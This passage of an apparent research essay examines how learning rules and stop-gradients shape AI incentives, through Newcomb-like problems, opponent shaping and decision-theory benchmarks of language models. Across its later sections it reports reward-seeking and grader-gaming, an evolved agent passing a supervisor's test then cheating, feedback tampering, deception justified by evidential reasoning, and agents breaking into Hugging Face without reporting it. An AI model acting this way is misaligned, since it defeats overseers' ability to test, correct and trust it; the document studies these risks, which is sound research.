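Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy. But a learner may not be able to reach it. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, you and Death each go to either Damascus or Aleppo, and you survive only if you choose different cities. Death can read your policy and chooses each city with the same probability you do. If surviving is worth 10, staying in Damascus with probability x earns 20x(1 − x) on average. The best policy is to choose each city half the time, which earns 5, and it is also the only ratifiable policy.

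An ε-greedy learner picks its favourite action except when it occasionally explores at random. It never mixes its actions evenly, so it cannot converge here. It favours one city until its estimates show that Death is there too, and then it switches. A softmax learner can mix, because it gives each action a probability that rises smoothly with the action's estimated value. In simulations of a version where the best policy was to flee to Aleppo two thirds of the time, softmax learners reliably found that policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

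Softmax learners can fail on other problems. Bell and colleagues construct one with three actions, where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability. Whenever the learner gets close to that policy, its updates push it away, and they prove that its policy almost surely never converges. They also simulate a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds, and the opponent chooses moves with the learner's own probabilities. ε-greedy learners keep switching between moves, and each cycle lasts longer than the one before. They suspect but could not prove that even the long-run frequency of each move never converges.

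These examples deliberately exaggerate the problem. Bell and colleagues think most real situations are only partly Newcomblike, since most of a self-driving car's surroundings respond to the car's actions rather than its policy. They therefore consider value-based learning a reasonable starting point, if designers can detect and correct its failures.

### What the predictor sees

Some writers expect reinforcement learning agents to one-box because one-boxing earns more money. Oesterheld (2018) argues in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* that an agent will act as evidential decision theory recommends if it faces many similar problems and repeats the actions that high rewards have followed. Rounds of one-boxing tend to end with a million dollars and rounds of two-boxing with a thousand, so the agent learns to one-box.

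The argument is correct if rounds of one-boxing really do go better, and whether they do depends on what the predictor uses to make its prediction:

| The predictor uses | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | Training leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random seed, which reveals the action | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-boxing |
| A guess about the action that is right 99% of the time | $990,000 | $11,000 | One-boxing |
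| The agent's current probability p | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 | Two-boxing |
| The agent's choice in the previous round | $1,000 less now, $1,000,000 more next round | $1,000 more now, $1,000,000 less next round | One-boxing, unless the agent counts only the current round |

In the last case the prediction depends on an action, so the learner receives the effect as an ordinary delayed reward. A learner with a one-step horizon, such as one trained with MONA, would ignore that reward and two-box.

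A learner can also draw the wrong conclusion from old data. Suppose the predictor reads p, and the agent spends half its rounds at p = 0.9 and half at p = 0.1. If it pools all its data, one-boxing averages $820,000 and two-boxing $181,000, because most of the one-boxing happened while the box was usually full. The agent would then one-box more. But if it keeps exploring, it will find that two-boxing pays $1,000 more at its new policy, and by the theorem it cannot settle on one-boxing. If it stops exploring, it may one-box forever, because it no longer collects the evidence that would change its estimate.

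### An offer that costs causal decision theorists money

Few causal decision theorists have given up their theory because two-boxers earn less than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. They can reply that the predictor favours one-boxers, and that someone who takes both boxes gets the most money available to her. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, therefore looked for a case where the agent could walk away without losing anything but chooses to pay.

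A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both of them know that her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing the money, so his expected result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

Causal decision theory recommends buying a box anyway. The contents are already fixed, and the seller cannot have predicted that he would take both, so at least one box is full. The buyer's probabilities for the two boxes therefore add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is one half or more. For that box, he calculates

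0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

A second version turns the expected loss into a certain one. The day before the sale, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows he would buy a box the next day and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and they often use Dutch books to argue for maximising expected utility.

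The seller needs only a slight edge, which weakens the reply that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in each box instead of $3. The buyer still values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, while a box he takes is worth 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95. People are at least this predictable in some games. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly by running it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that accurate predictors are possible and describes in detail how one could work, in answer to philosophers who dismiss Newcomb's problem as science fiction.

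A better reply is that the buyer should toss a coin. If the seller can't foresee how it lands, the box he takes is full at least half the time, and he makes $0.50 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that orthodox causal decision theory never requires him to toss the coin, because under that theory randomising is at best as good as picking the better-looking box. The seller can also adapt by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise. Then no choice is ratifiable. If he expects to randomise, he should buy nothing, but if he expects to buy nothing, both boxes are probably full and he should buy one.

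Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who defends causal decision theory, thinks Oesterheld and Conitzer have misapplied it. His blog post *More troublesome sequential choices* argues that a choice should maximise expected utility by the beliefs the agent has when he makes it. As soon as the buyer leans toward one box, he has evidence that it is empty, so he should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit, while an evidential decision theorist buys nothing and makes none. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable, and Schwarz sees no appeal in the view that buying is right. On this defence, the theory doesn't recommend a loss, but it also makes no recommendation against a good enough predictor.

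Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss two further repairs. In the first, the agent follows the plan that causal decision theory would have chosen at the start. It then refuses to pay the $0.20, but it still buys a box when there is only one decision to make. In the second, the agent uses several probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution under which that option does worst. Each box is probably empty under one of the distributions, so this agent buys neither, and it can still two-box in Newcomb's problem.

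A policy-gradient learner that meets the offer every day does better than the buyer in the philosophical example. If the seller foresees each purchase with 75% accuracy, buying earns −$0.25 on average and declining earns 0, so the learner stops buying. If she instead reads the learner's probabilities and draws her prediction from them, a box that the learner buys with probability b earns an average of 3(1 − b) − 1 = 2 − 3b dollars per purchase. Each box becomes less attractive the more often the learner buys it, so the learner splits its purchases evenly between the two boxes and makes $0.50 a day. The best policy is to buy each box a third of the time and nothing otherwise, which makes $0.67. Ignoring the parameter channel therefore costs the learner 17 cents a day, but it still profits at the seller's expense. The offer is more dangerous to an agent that meets it for the first time and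 reasons about it causally, since that agent has no past losses to learn from.

### Learners that shape other learners

The other party may also be a learner that changes its policy in response to the agent's. In ordinary multi-agent training, each agent improves its policy as if the others' parameters were constant. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls such an agent a naive learner and proposes an alternative, LOLA, in which the agent accounts for its influence on the opponent's next update.

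Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected rewards, and θ₁ and θ₂ their parameters. LOLA assumes that the opponent will take one naive step of size η, and agent 1 maximises its reward after that step. With its own step size δ, the two updates for θ₁ are

naive: δ ∇₁V₁
LOLA: δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

In the extra term, ∇₂V₁ measures how agent 1's reward changes with agent 2's parameters, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's parameters alter the direction in which agent 2 learns. LOLA also uses a stop-gradient, treating ∇₂V₁ as a constant when it differentiates agent 1's reward after agent 2's step, so the extra term contains only agent 1's influence on what agent 2 learns.

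Foerster and colleagues tested both rules in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Over 50 runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, which means they defected almost all the time. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and most of them learned tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

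When a LOLA learner played a naive one, the LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. The LOLA learner exploited its opponent by shaping what it learned, but this shaping also left the naive learner better off than it would have been against another naive learner. The result supports the objection only in part, because an agent that ignores its influence on others can still benefit from playing against one that doesn't.

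LOLA needs the opponent's parameters or a good estimate of them. In a game where two agents collect coins and harm each other by taking the wrong colour, LOLA learners took their own colour about 80% of the time when they had full access to the opponent's parameters, and about 60% when they had to infer them from its behaviour. LOLA also assumes the opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it could shape the other without having to adapt in return.

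*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a second family of methods that avoids LOLA's one-step view. An outer learner observes how an inner agent's behaviour changes the opponent over many updates and learns to steer those changes, without needing a formula for the opponent's learning rule.

Letting agents read each other's policies doesn't help if they learn naively. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) tested pairs of learners that started close to a policy that cooperates with cooperators and is hard to exploit. Both naive and LOLA pairs cooperated at first, but the naive pairs drifted toward defection while the LOLA pairs kept cooperating. Transparency made the reward depend on the policy, but the naive learning rule gave no credit for having a policy that others could trust.

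More recent work achieves cooperation without a special learning rule. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents with memory on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, without being told which. The agents learned to cooperate with each other, even with a standard policy-gradient method.

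Weis and colleagues explain that to do well against many strategies, an agent has to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and adapt to it, which makes it vulnerable to extortion. When the researchers froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to force it into unfair cooperation. But when two extortionate agents played each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation, and training reinforced this. The agents went back to defecting if the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told each agent who its opponent was.

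The standard method still ignored the parameter channel in this experiment. It succeeded because the opponents responded to actions within the game, so training could credit an agent's earlier cooperation for its later rewards. Repeated interaction therefore removes much of the disadvantage, unless the designer has also shortened the agent's horizon. The objection is strongest when the agent interacts only once with someone who has read its policy.

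### Choosing between whole policies

A method that compares whole policies by their results restores the missing term. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads p, a policy that one-boxes 10% of the time earns $100,900 a round, and one that does so 90% of the time earns $900,100. An outer loop, such as population-based training, keeps the second policy. Earnings rise by $799,200 when p rises by 0.8, a slope of $999,000. This is the full derivative, which the outer loop finds without a model of the predictor. In the copies' prisoner's dilemma, the same two values of p give payoffs of 1.29 and 2.89, so selection favours cooperation.

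The comparison works only if the predictor responds to each policy separately. Suppose it cannot tell the two policies apart and fills the box half the time for both, to match their average. The first policy then earns $500,900 and the second $500,100, so selection favours two-boxing. A car company would have this problem if it tested careful and aggressive software in identical cars, because other drivers would respond to the reputation of the whole fleet.

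Running every candidate policy also takes a lot of resources. Bell and colleagues point to methods that learn to predict a policy's expected reward from the policy itself. In principle, these methods would avoid the failures of learners that assign values only to actions, but it is unclear how practical they are.

The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* works in a similar way. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. When such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to several possible worlds, it judges each policy by how well it does in the worst of them. At every step, the agent in the paper calculates this worst-case value for each policy on a list, picks the policy with the highest value, and draws an action from it.

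The threshold of 55% accuracy in the Newcomb experiment comes from its payoffs of $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, the chance that the opaque box is full is p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The average reward is ten times that chance plus (1 − p), which rises with p when 10(2α − 1) − 1 is positive, or when α is above 0.55. With Newcomb's original amounts, the threshold would be 50.05%.

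The agent's correct choices on both sides of the threshold show that it can handle predictors by evaluating policies, but not that it can learn to do so, because the researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. Pessimism probably contributed little, since any agent that maximised average reward over the same list of policies would have made the same choices.

Other experiments in the paper did test the infra-Bayesian agent's pessimism. Agents chose between two arms of a slot machine, and the better arm could carry a small risk of losing 1,000. When nearly all the machines were risky but an ordinary Bayesian agent started out 99% sure that its machine was safe, its median regret (its shortfall from the best policy) was about 610, compared with about 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When nearly all the machines were safe and the Bayesian agent knew it, its median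 regret was 0.4, compared with about 40 for the infra-Bayesian agent. Judging policies by the worst case therefore leads to more regret when the world is mostly harmless.

A causal reasoner can sometimes reach the best policy without evaluating policies. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) develops the idea that if the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. If it thinks the two are equally likely, one-boxing has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to put the million in the box and a 50% chance of losing $1,000, so causal decision theory prefers one-boxing by $499,500. Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs of this kind make the best policy acceptable to a causal decision theorist whenever the predictor's response changes smoothly with the agent's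 policy, but this can fail when the response jumps.

Training can use the same idea if the predictor actually runs the agent. The program records the simulated choice and credits it with the reward that follows. One-boxing in the simulation is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing, and the score-function estimator leaves out this term.

A designer may not want to restore that term, because a supervisor who tests an agent before deployment is also a predictor. The evolution strategy in Langlois and Everitt's experiment learned to pass the supervisor's test and cheat afterwards because it compared whole policies.

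## Whether a trained model ignores what its training ignored

A stop-gradient removes a term from a model's updates without erasing any of its learned information. A recommender that never got credit for agitating its readers can still contain accurate information about what agitates them. Supporters and critics of these designs disagree about whether the trained model will ever act on that information.

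Uesato and colleagues distinguish between analysing an objective, an algorithm and a learned model. To analyse an objective, a researcher assumes that the agent maximises a known quantity and asks what such an agent would do. Most work with causal influence diagrams analyses objectives. To analyse an algorithm, the researcher starts from the code and works out where the updates lead. The two analyses can reach different conclusions, as they did for the corrected and uncorrected versions of decoupled Q-learning. Uesato and colleagues' proofs concern the algorithm. They thought it might be desirable to analyse learned models too, but called the feasibility of this an open problem.

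Their proofs use two definitions. An algorithm has aligned update incentives if its expected update never lowers the policy's expected approval in any situation. It has aligned convergence incentives if the policy ends up, with probability 1, choosing the actions that the supervisor most approves of. The second definition explicitly sets aside exploration and generalization. The analysis also assumes an agent that stores separate numbers for each situation, so the proofs do not cover what a neural network does in situations it has never met. Uesato and colleagues therefore leave open whether an agent could still be inclined to tamper after training in which good checks had prevented all tampering.

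### Nothing reinforced the behaviour

The argument that the property carries over to the trained model is that training strengthens whatever earned credit, and no update gave credit for the ignored effect. Nothing in training therefore pushes a model that starts with no tendency to manipulate people to develop one. If manipulation also has a downside, such as wasting a few steps, training weakens any existing tendency, as it did in the MONA agents that unlearned how to block the camera.

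Treutlein and Hudson apply this reasoning to a forecaster that learns from historical data. It can learn to match its forecasts to its beliefs, but it may never learn to steer events, because steering brings no advantage on data about the past.

However, the same data cannot rule out steering. Suppose one forecaster reports the probability it believes, and another reports whichever forecast has the best expected score. The two give identical answers on past events, no matter how many are tested, because the forecast can't change the outcome. They differ once people read the forecasts, as in the fuel-shortage example. Treutlein and Hudson accept that a model's behaviour then depends on the kind of reasoning it learned, and that it may pursue a different objective on new cases even if its training set the right incentives.

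Simpler systems have already failed in this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

### Habits from other tasks

Uesato and colleagues suggest studying generalization first in simple models where situations share parameters. The smallest such model has one parameter and two tasks. Suppose an assistant haggles with sellers on its user's behalf and also recommends articles to the user. With probability p, it chooses its words for how they will change the reader's mind, and p is the same in both tasks. In haggling, this earns 1 more per task. In recommending, a stop-gradient removes the benefit, and the manipulative headline is slightly less appealing, which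 costs 0.2. The average slope with respect to p is then

tasks equally common: 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.4
one task in ten is haggling: 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.08.

In the first case, p rises to 1, and the assistant manipulates its user even though every update from the recommending task pushed p down. In the second case, p falls to 0, and the assistant also stops persuading sellers. With a separate parameter for each task, the assistant would persuade sellers without manipulating its user.

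A large network can learn to keep the two tasks apart, but training only pushes it to do so for tasks it meets in training. On a new task, such as advising a patient, it may behave as it does in either of the two. If the manipulative headline had carried no penalty, recommending would have contributed a slope of 0, leaving any push from another task, or any habit left over from earlier training, to determine whether the network manipulates.

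Language models go through several stages of training, and adding a stop-gradient to one stage does not control what the model learns in the others. Ordinary reinforcement learning might teach a model reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls this a natural hypothesis about trained models, because the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to ask when reward-seeking would win out over behaviours that earn reward without any thought of it. In the toy model, reward-seeking can dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training tasks are diverse enough. The intuition is that thinking about the grader can earn reward in every task, while a trick that works in one task is reinforced only there. The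 post presents the application of this result to real training as a hypothesis.

### What Kimi learned from defecting

A model can also discover a useful effect by reasoning while it is in use. Suppose an operator asks a recommender to get more readers to return. If the model has learned from text that angry people come back, it could plan to make readers angry, even if no update had rewarded doing so.

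*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* shows reasoning of this kind and its suppression by training. One prompt described two market stalls, each run by a copy of the same model, that had to choose between holding and slashing their prices. At the start of training, Kimi K2.6 found the parameter channel by reasoning about the problem. It argued at length that a copy reading the same sheet would reach the same conclusion, and it held its price. The training rule gave no credit for that channel, so over 70 steps it pushed the model toward defection.

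The change spread well beyond the training tasks. When the researchers asked 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, the trained model named causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as it had before training. They also tested it on DTBench, which the research group Epoch AI describes as 537 handcrafted questions about Newcomb-like problems. Of these, 407 test whether a model understands the theories, and 130 ask what it would do or which view it prefers. Among the 130, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two changed the other way. Of the 24 questions behind the first group, only three were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while seven involved a predictor and three were abstract.

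This is the best available evidence that a model can learn to ignore what its learning rule leaves out. But the rule penalized cooperation, so training discouraged using the channel. A stop-gradient would not discourage an effect that the model can produce without giving up any reward. A commenter also suggests that Kimi already associated causal decision theory with defecting in prisoner's dilemmas. Training may have taught Kimi to defect, and Kimi may have adopted the theory because it is the usual label for that behaviour.

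The old reasoning also survived the training that suppressed it, and a single word in the prompt was enough to bring it back. After training, the model answered yes in 18 of 20 samples when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy, up from none before. But when asked whether LessWrong, an internet forum where most people favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it never answered yes, before or after training. In its written reasoning, it persuaded itself to agree with the forum.

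The researchers chose their setup to make the effect easy to observe, and they expect the pressure in ordinary multi-agent training to be weaker and noisier. They also think further training might easily override it.

### Which decision theory current models favour

Leading models don't favour causal decision theory, although one would expect them to if the learning rule were the main influence on their views. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published the questions that became DTBench and found that models that understood decision theory better agreed more with evidential decision theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reproduces this result with newer models. Their agreement with evidential decision theory also rose when they had more time to think.

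The models may favour a third theory, functional decision theory, which recommends choosing as if you were setting the output of your whole decision procedure, wherever someone runs or predicts it. It recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, as evidential decision theory does, but the two theories sometimes recommend different choices. Anthropic looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 had worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, the model judged that evidential decision theory would recommend the same choice, and it always gave that answer. In the other 12, it judged that the recommendations differed, and it followed functional decision theory ten times. When the researchers in the Kimi experiment asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for their favourite theory, each named functional decision theory 100 times out of 100.

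These answers are an uncertain guide to what the models would do. One of the 12 cases was a blackmail puzzle in which evidential decision theory recommends paying and the other two theories recommend refusing. Mythos 5 refused, but in its reasoning it also identified the academic paper the puzzle came from and noted the expected answer. Some questions measure something other than which decision theory a model favors. *Opus 4.7 Part 1: The Model Card* gives the example of a question about whether an assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that a program will make an AI agent behave more in line with causal decision theory. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as favoring causal decision theory.

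A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, collected 5,760 answers from large language models on Newcomb-type problems and found about 84% support for evidential decision theory. The models scored 93.8% on questions about what that theory recommends but only 48.7% on questions about causal decision theory, so some of them may have rejected a theory they couldn't apply. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models that understand both theories best favor the evidential answer most strongly.

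The preference most likely comes from the models' training text. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reports an informal test in which every model chose one box. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post noticed that some of the models called the predictor "Omega", which is that forum's name for it but not one most philosophers would use. In the same author's pilot tests, cooperating with a copy was less popular than one-boxing, although the two problems have the same structure. This is what we would expect if the models had learned a famous answer without the general principle behind it.

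Reinforcement learning may have had little effect on which decision theory models prefer. Policy gradients favour causal decision theory only where the reward depends on the policy as well as on the sampled action, and the reward for solving a maths problem doesn't depend on the policy. One of DTBench's developers takes the results as a sign that AI companies have not yet done much of the relevant multi-agent training. Companies may also reward a team of copies for its joint result, which would favour cooperation. The models' preferences are therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that a trained model ignores what its training ignored, but they show that a model can argue fluently for taking account of an effect that the usual learning rules leave out.

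### Models that learn to please the grader

Studies of reward hacking give more direct evidence of how a learned habit spreads. Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, wanted to measure how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Telling the model in a prompt is unreliable, because models can be suspicious of such claims. Instead, they trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward one way of writing a loop in Python, while some other authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers another way. For the second copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is then

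grader gap = how often the first copy uses the first style − how often the second copy does.

A model that ignores its grader and follows the other authority would have a negative gap, and one that always follows the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points.

They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. The gap grew as reinforcement learning went on, while the corresponding gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed close to zero. The effect also appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

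Training a model to hack also made it more responsive to graders in general. Redwood Research had separately trained two models to exploit flaws in their rewards. In the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, the gap moved far less, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the hacking less deeply. The result covers only two models and a harmless choice between two styles of loop, but it suggests that a model can learn something broader than the particular hacks that earned it reward.

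This matters for stop-gradients because a model may already be a reward-seeker when the designer applies one. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change only such a model's beliefs about its reward, not its motives. Training that gives no credit for manipulation could have the same result. The model would learn that this grader doesn't reward manipulation, and it would behave well until it was trained or tested with a grader that it thought did.

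Anthropic researchers looked for thoughts about graders in a version of Mythos 5 during training on coding tasks, using a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short descriptions. In some groups of tasks, the descriptions often mentioned a grader when the model's written reasoning did not. Most of these mentions were passive, but in some cases the model seemed to be choosing its actions to satisfy the grader. The tool can produce false descriptions, so the researchers checked the results against a second method, which broadly agreed. The findings confirm that a model can represent the process that scores it without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The researchers found less of this awareness in ordinary use than in training, and saw no sign that it had seriously harmed the model's alignment.

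### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They may have done so to find out how the evaluation scored them. According to a commenter on the Kimi experiment, none of the agents involved reported the break-in.

The case shows that agents already act outside the tasks they are given, which makes tampering a current problem. It is not evidence that the designs fail, because nobody has shown that OpenAI trained the agents involved with a path-specific objective, decoupled approval or any of the other designs.

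Some of the designs wouldn't remove the agents' motive to find out how they were scored, if they had one. An agent with no incentive to tamper with its score can still benefit from learning how the score works, because it can then choose actions that score higher. Training with a one-step horizon wouldn't reward a break-in that helps the agent only later, as long as the overseer didn't approve of the break-in itself.

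### Testing inheritance directly

The Kimi experiment compared one model before and after training with one rule, but a direct test would compare different rules. Researchers could train three copies of one pretrained model to serve simulated users. The first copy would get credit for everything that raised its reward, including changes in what the users want. The second would do the same task with a stop-gradient on those changes. The third would serve users whose wants never change.

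The researchers would then stop all training and give the copies tasks they had never seen, in which similar influence was available. A tutor, for example, might keep its pupils by making them dependent on it. The copies would have to be equally good at the new tasks, since an incompetent agent has few chances to manipulate anyone. If the second copy manipulated about as often as the first, the property would not have carried over. If it manipulated about as often as the third, the stop-gradient would have avoided teaching manipulation but left any earlier habits unchanged. Only if it manipulated less than the third would the training have taught it something like indifference or restraint.

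The result might depend on whether manipulation had a downside during training, as cooperation did for Kimi, so the researchers should run the test with and without one. They should also repeat it after a further stage of ordinary reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks, because a commercial model would probably go through one.

Højmark and colleagues' method could then help explain the result. The researchers would train some versions of the second copy on documents implying that graders reward lasting influence over users, and others on documents implying the opposite. A model that really ignored the channel would behave the same way in both cases. If its behaviour followed the documents, it would have learned only to do what its grader rewarded.

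## Which effects a designer should make a learner ignore

Even if a trained model were sure to ignore whatever its training ignored, the designer would still have to decide which effects training should ignore. In *Partial Agency*, Demski describes a forecaster's loss as depending on its parameters through a "legitimate" channel, the quality of a single forecast, and an "illegitimate" one, the effect of that forecast on later questions. The learning rule does not determine which channel is legitimate. The same update that stops an agent from corrupting its feedback also makes it take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and miss out on the million dollars.

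### The same update in both problems

In decoupled approval, the supervisor's answer to a query k is δ(k) + c(a), where δ(k) is the true approval of k and c(a) is the corruption from the separately drawn action a.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure when the predictor reads the policy. To fill the opaque box with probability p, the predictor can draw an action b from the agent's policy and put the money in if b is one-boxing. The agent then makes its own choice k and receives m(k) + M(b). Here m(k) is $1,000 for two-boxing and nothing for one-boxing, and M(b) is the content of the opaque box. The expected updates are

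decoupled approval: E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c(a)] · E[∇log π(k)]
Newcomb's problem: E[m(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[M(b)] · E[∇log π(k)].

The last factor is zero in both lines. Uesato and colleagues use this to remove the corruption from the update, and in Newcomb's problem it removes the million-dollar payoff from the update.

The numbers can match too. In the earlier example, working earned an approval of 1, while tampering earned 0 but added 10 to every answer. Suppose the opaque box holds $10,000 instead of a million, and count the money in thousands:

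| | Agent tampers with probability q | Agent one-boxes with probability p |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for tampering or one-boxing | 10q | 10p |
| Average score for working or two-boxing | 1 + 10q | 1 + 10p |
| Overall average | 1 + 9q | 1 + 9p |
| Action term | −1 | −1 |
| Parameter term | +10 | +10 |
| Result of training | Never tampers | Never one-boxes |

A method that uses only these numbers cannot learn to one-box without also learning to tamper. An outer loop that compares whole policies favours one-boxing, but it would also prefer an agent that tampers 90% of the time (averaging 9.1) to one that tampers 10% of the time (averaging 1.9). A designer who adds policy-level selection to a decoupled learner therefore needs to select on a score that tampering can't corrupt.

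The two problems differ only in what the 10 represents. In Newcomb's problem it is money somebody can spend, and in the other it is a false entry in a record. The designer has to supply that information because the rewards don't contain it.

### Cooperating with a future self

The designer's intentions matter just as much in the unit test where an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Krueger and colleagues count cooperation as failure in this test, although it earns the agent more reward in the long run.

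A decision theorist might well call the cooperating agent the successful one. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* argues that writers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. It proposes comparing theories by how well a population would do if everyone in it had to follow the same one. If we treat the agent's successive steps as the population, cooperation does better by ½ per step.

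Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem odd to want an agent that counts only its present reward. They want one because changing the environment can only increase later rewards, so such an agent has no incentive to change it. Whether this is desirable depends on what the environment's state represents. If cooperating means recharging a robot's battery, an agent that ignores the later benefit will let the battery run flat. If cooperating means making a user more gullible, the same reward structure describes manipulation. The test counts cooperating as a failure in both cases because it measures whether a learning rule hides an incentive, not whether a designer should hide it.

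The blog post *Open Problems with Myopia* uses a similar example, in which pressing a button adds 1 to the agent's reward now and subtracts 10 in the next episode. The post compares this to the marshmallow test, where a child who waits gets a larger treat. In the post's example, however, the desired agent presses the button, because refraining stands for deception. A model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goals later is also giving up reward now for more reward later.

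According to the post, a one-step horizon may not be enough to make an agent press the button. If the agents at successive steps all reason alike, one that refrains can infer that its predecessor also refrained, so it gives up 1 but expects to have been spared a loss of 10. The same evidential reasoning recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and an agent that learns it there may also use it to justify deception.

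### When ignoring a channel helps

The register that stores an agent's feedback is a good candidate for a stop-gradient. It is delicate and fairly stable, and outsiders don't base their treatment of the agent on its policy toward the register. An agent that ignores its effects on the register loses only false reward.

A power station's cooling system isn't delicate, so the designer should reward the learner for keeping the plant at the right temperature. A learner that ignored its effect on the temperature would have no reason to keep the plant cool. A reader's political opinions are delicate but may not be stable, so the designer should make the learner ignore its effect on them and also limit what the learner can do.

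The case changes when others respond to the policy itself. Suppose a partner pays V to agents it expects to keep a commitment, and keeping the commitment costs the agent C. The partner bases its payment on the agent's policy in a fraction λ of rounds and on something unrelated in the rest. If the agent keeps the commitment with probability p, the slope of its average reward with respect to p is

λV − C.

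A learner that ignores the parameter channel is trained only on the −C term, so it always breaks the commitment. If λV is greater than C, it earns λV − C less per round than the best policy. Otherwise it loses nothing. In Newcomb's problem V is $1,000,000 and C is $1,000, so the learner loses money if the predictor reads its policy in more than one round in a thousand. If the prize were $1,500, it would lose money only if the predictor read its policy in more than two thirds of rounds. Partners who judge an agent by its past actions do not create this loss, because a learner with a long enough horizon is still trained on the later rewards those actions bring.

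A supervisor who tests an agent before deployment also responds to its policy, by deciding whether to let it act. Because Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategy took this effect into account, it learned to behave well only during the test. Ignoring how a reader of the policy responds is therefore a mistake only if the reader rewards a commitment that the designer also wants the agent to keep.

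### Changing a reward function to win trust

The same act can be both tampering and commitment. Everitt and colleagues raise the possibility of an agent changing a readable reward function to show that it will cooperate.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each and a lone defector earns 5. Suppose the agent's partner can read its reward function and cooperates only if that function makes cooperation the agent's best response. The agent can add a penalty of 3 to its reward function for exploiting a cooperator, which reduces the reward for doing so from 5 to 2. Cooperation is then its best response, so both players cooperate. The agent earns 3 instead of 1, which is a gain even by its original reward function.

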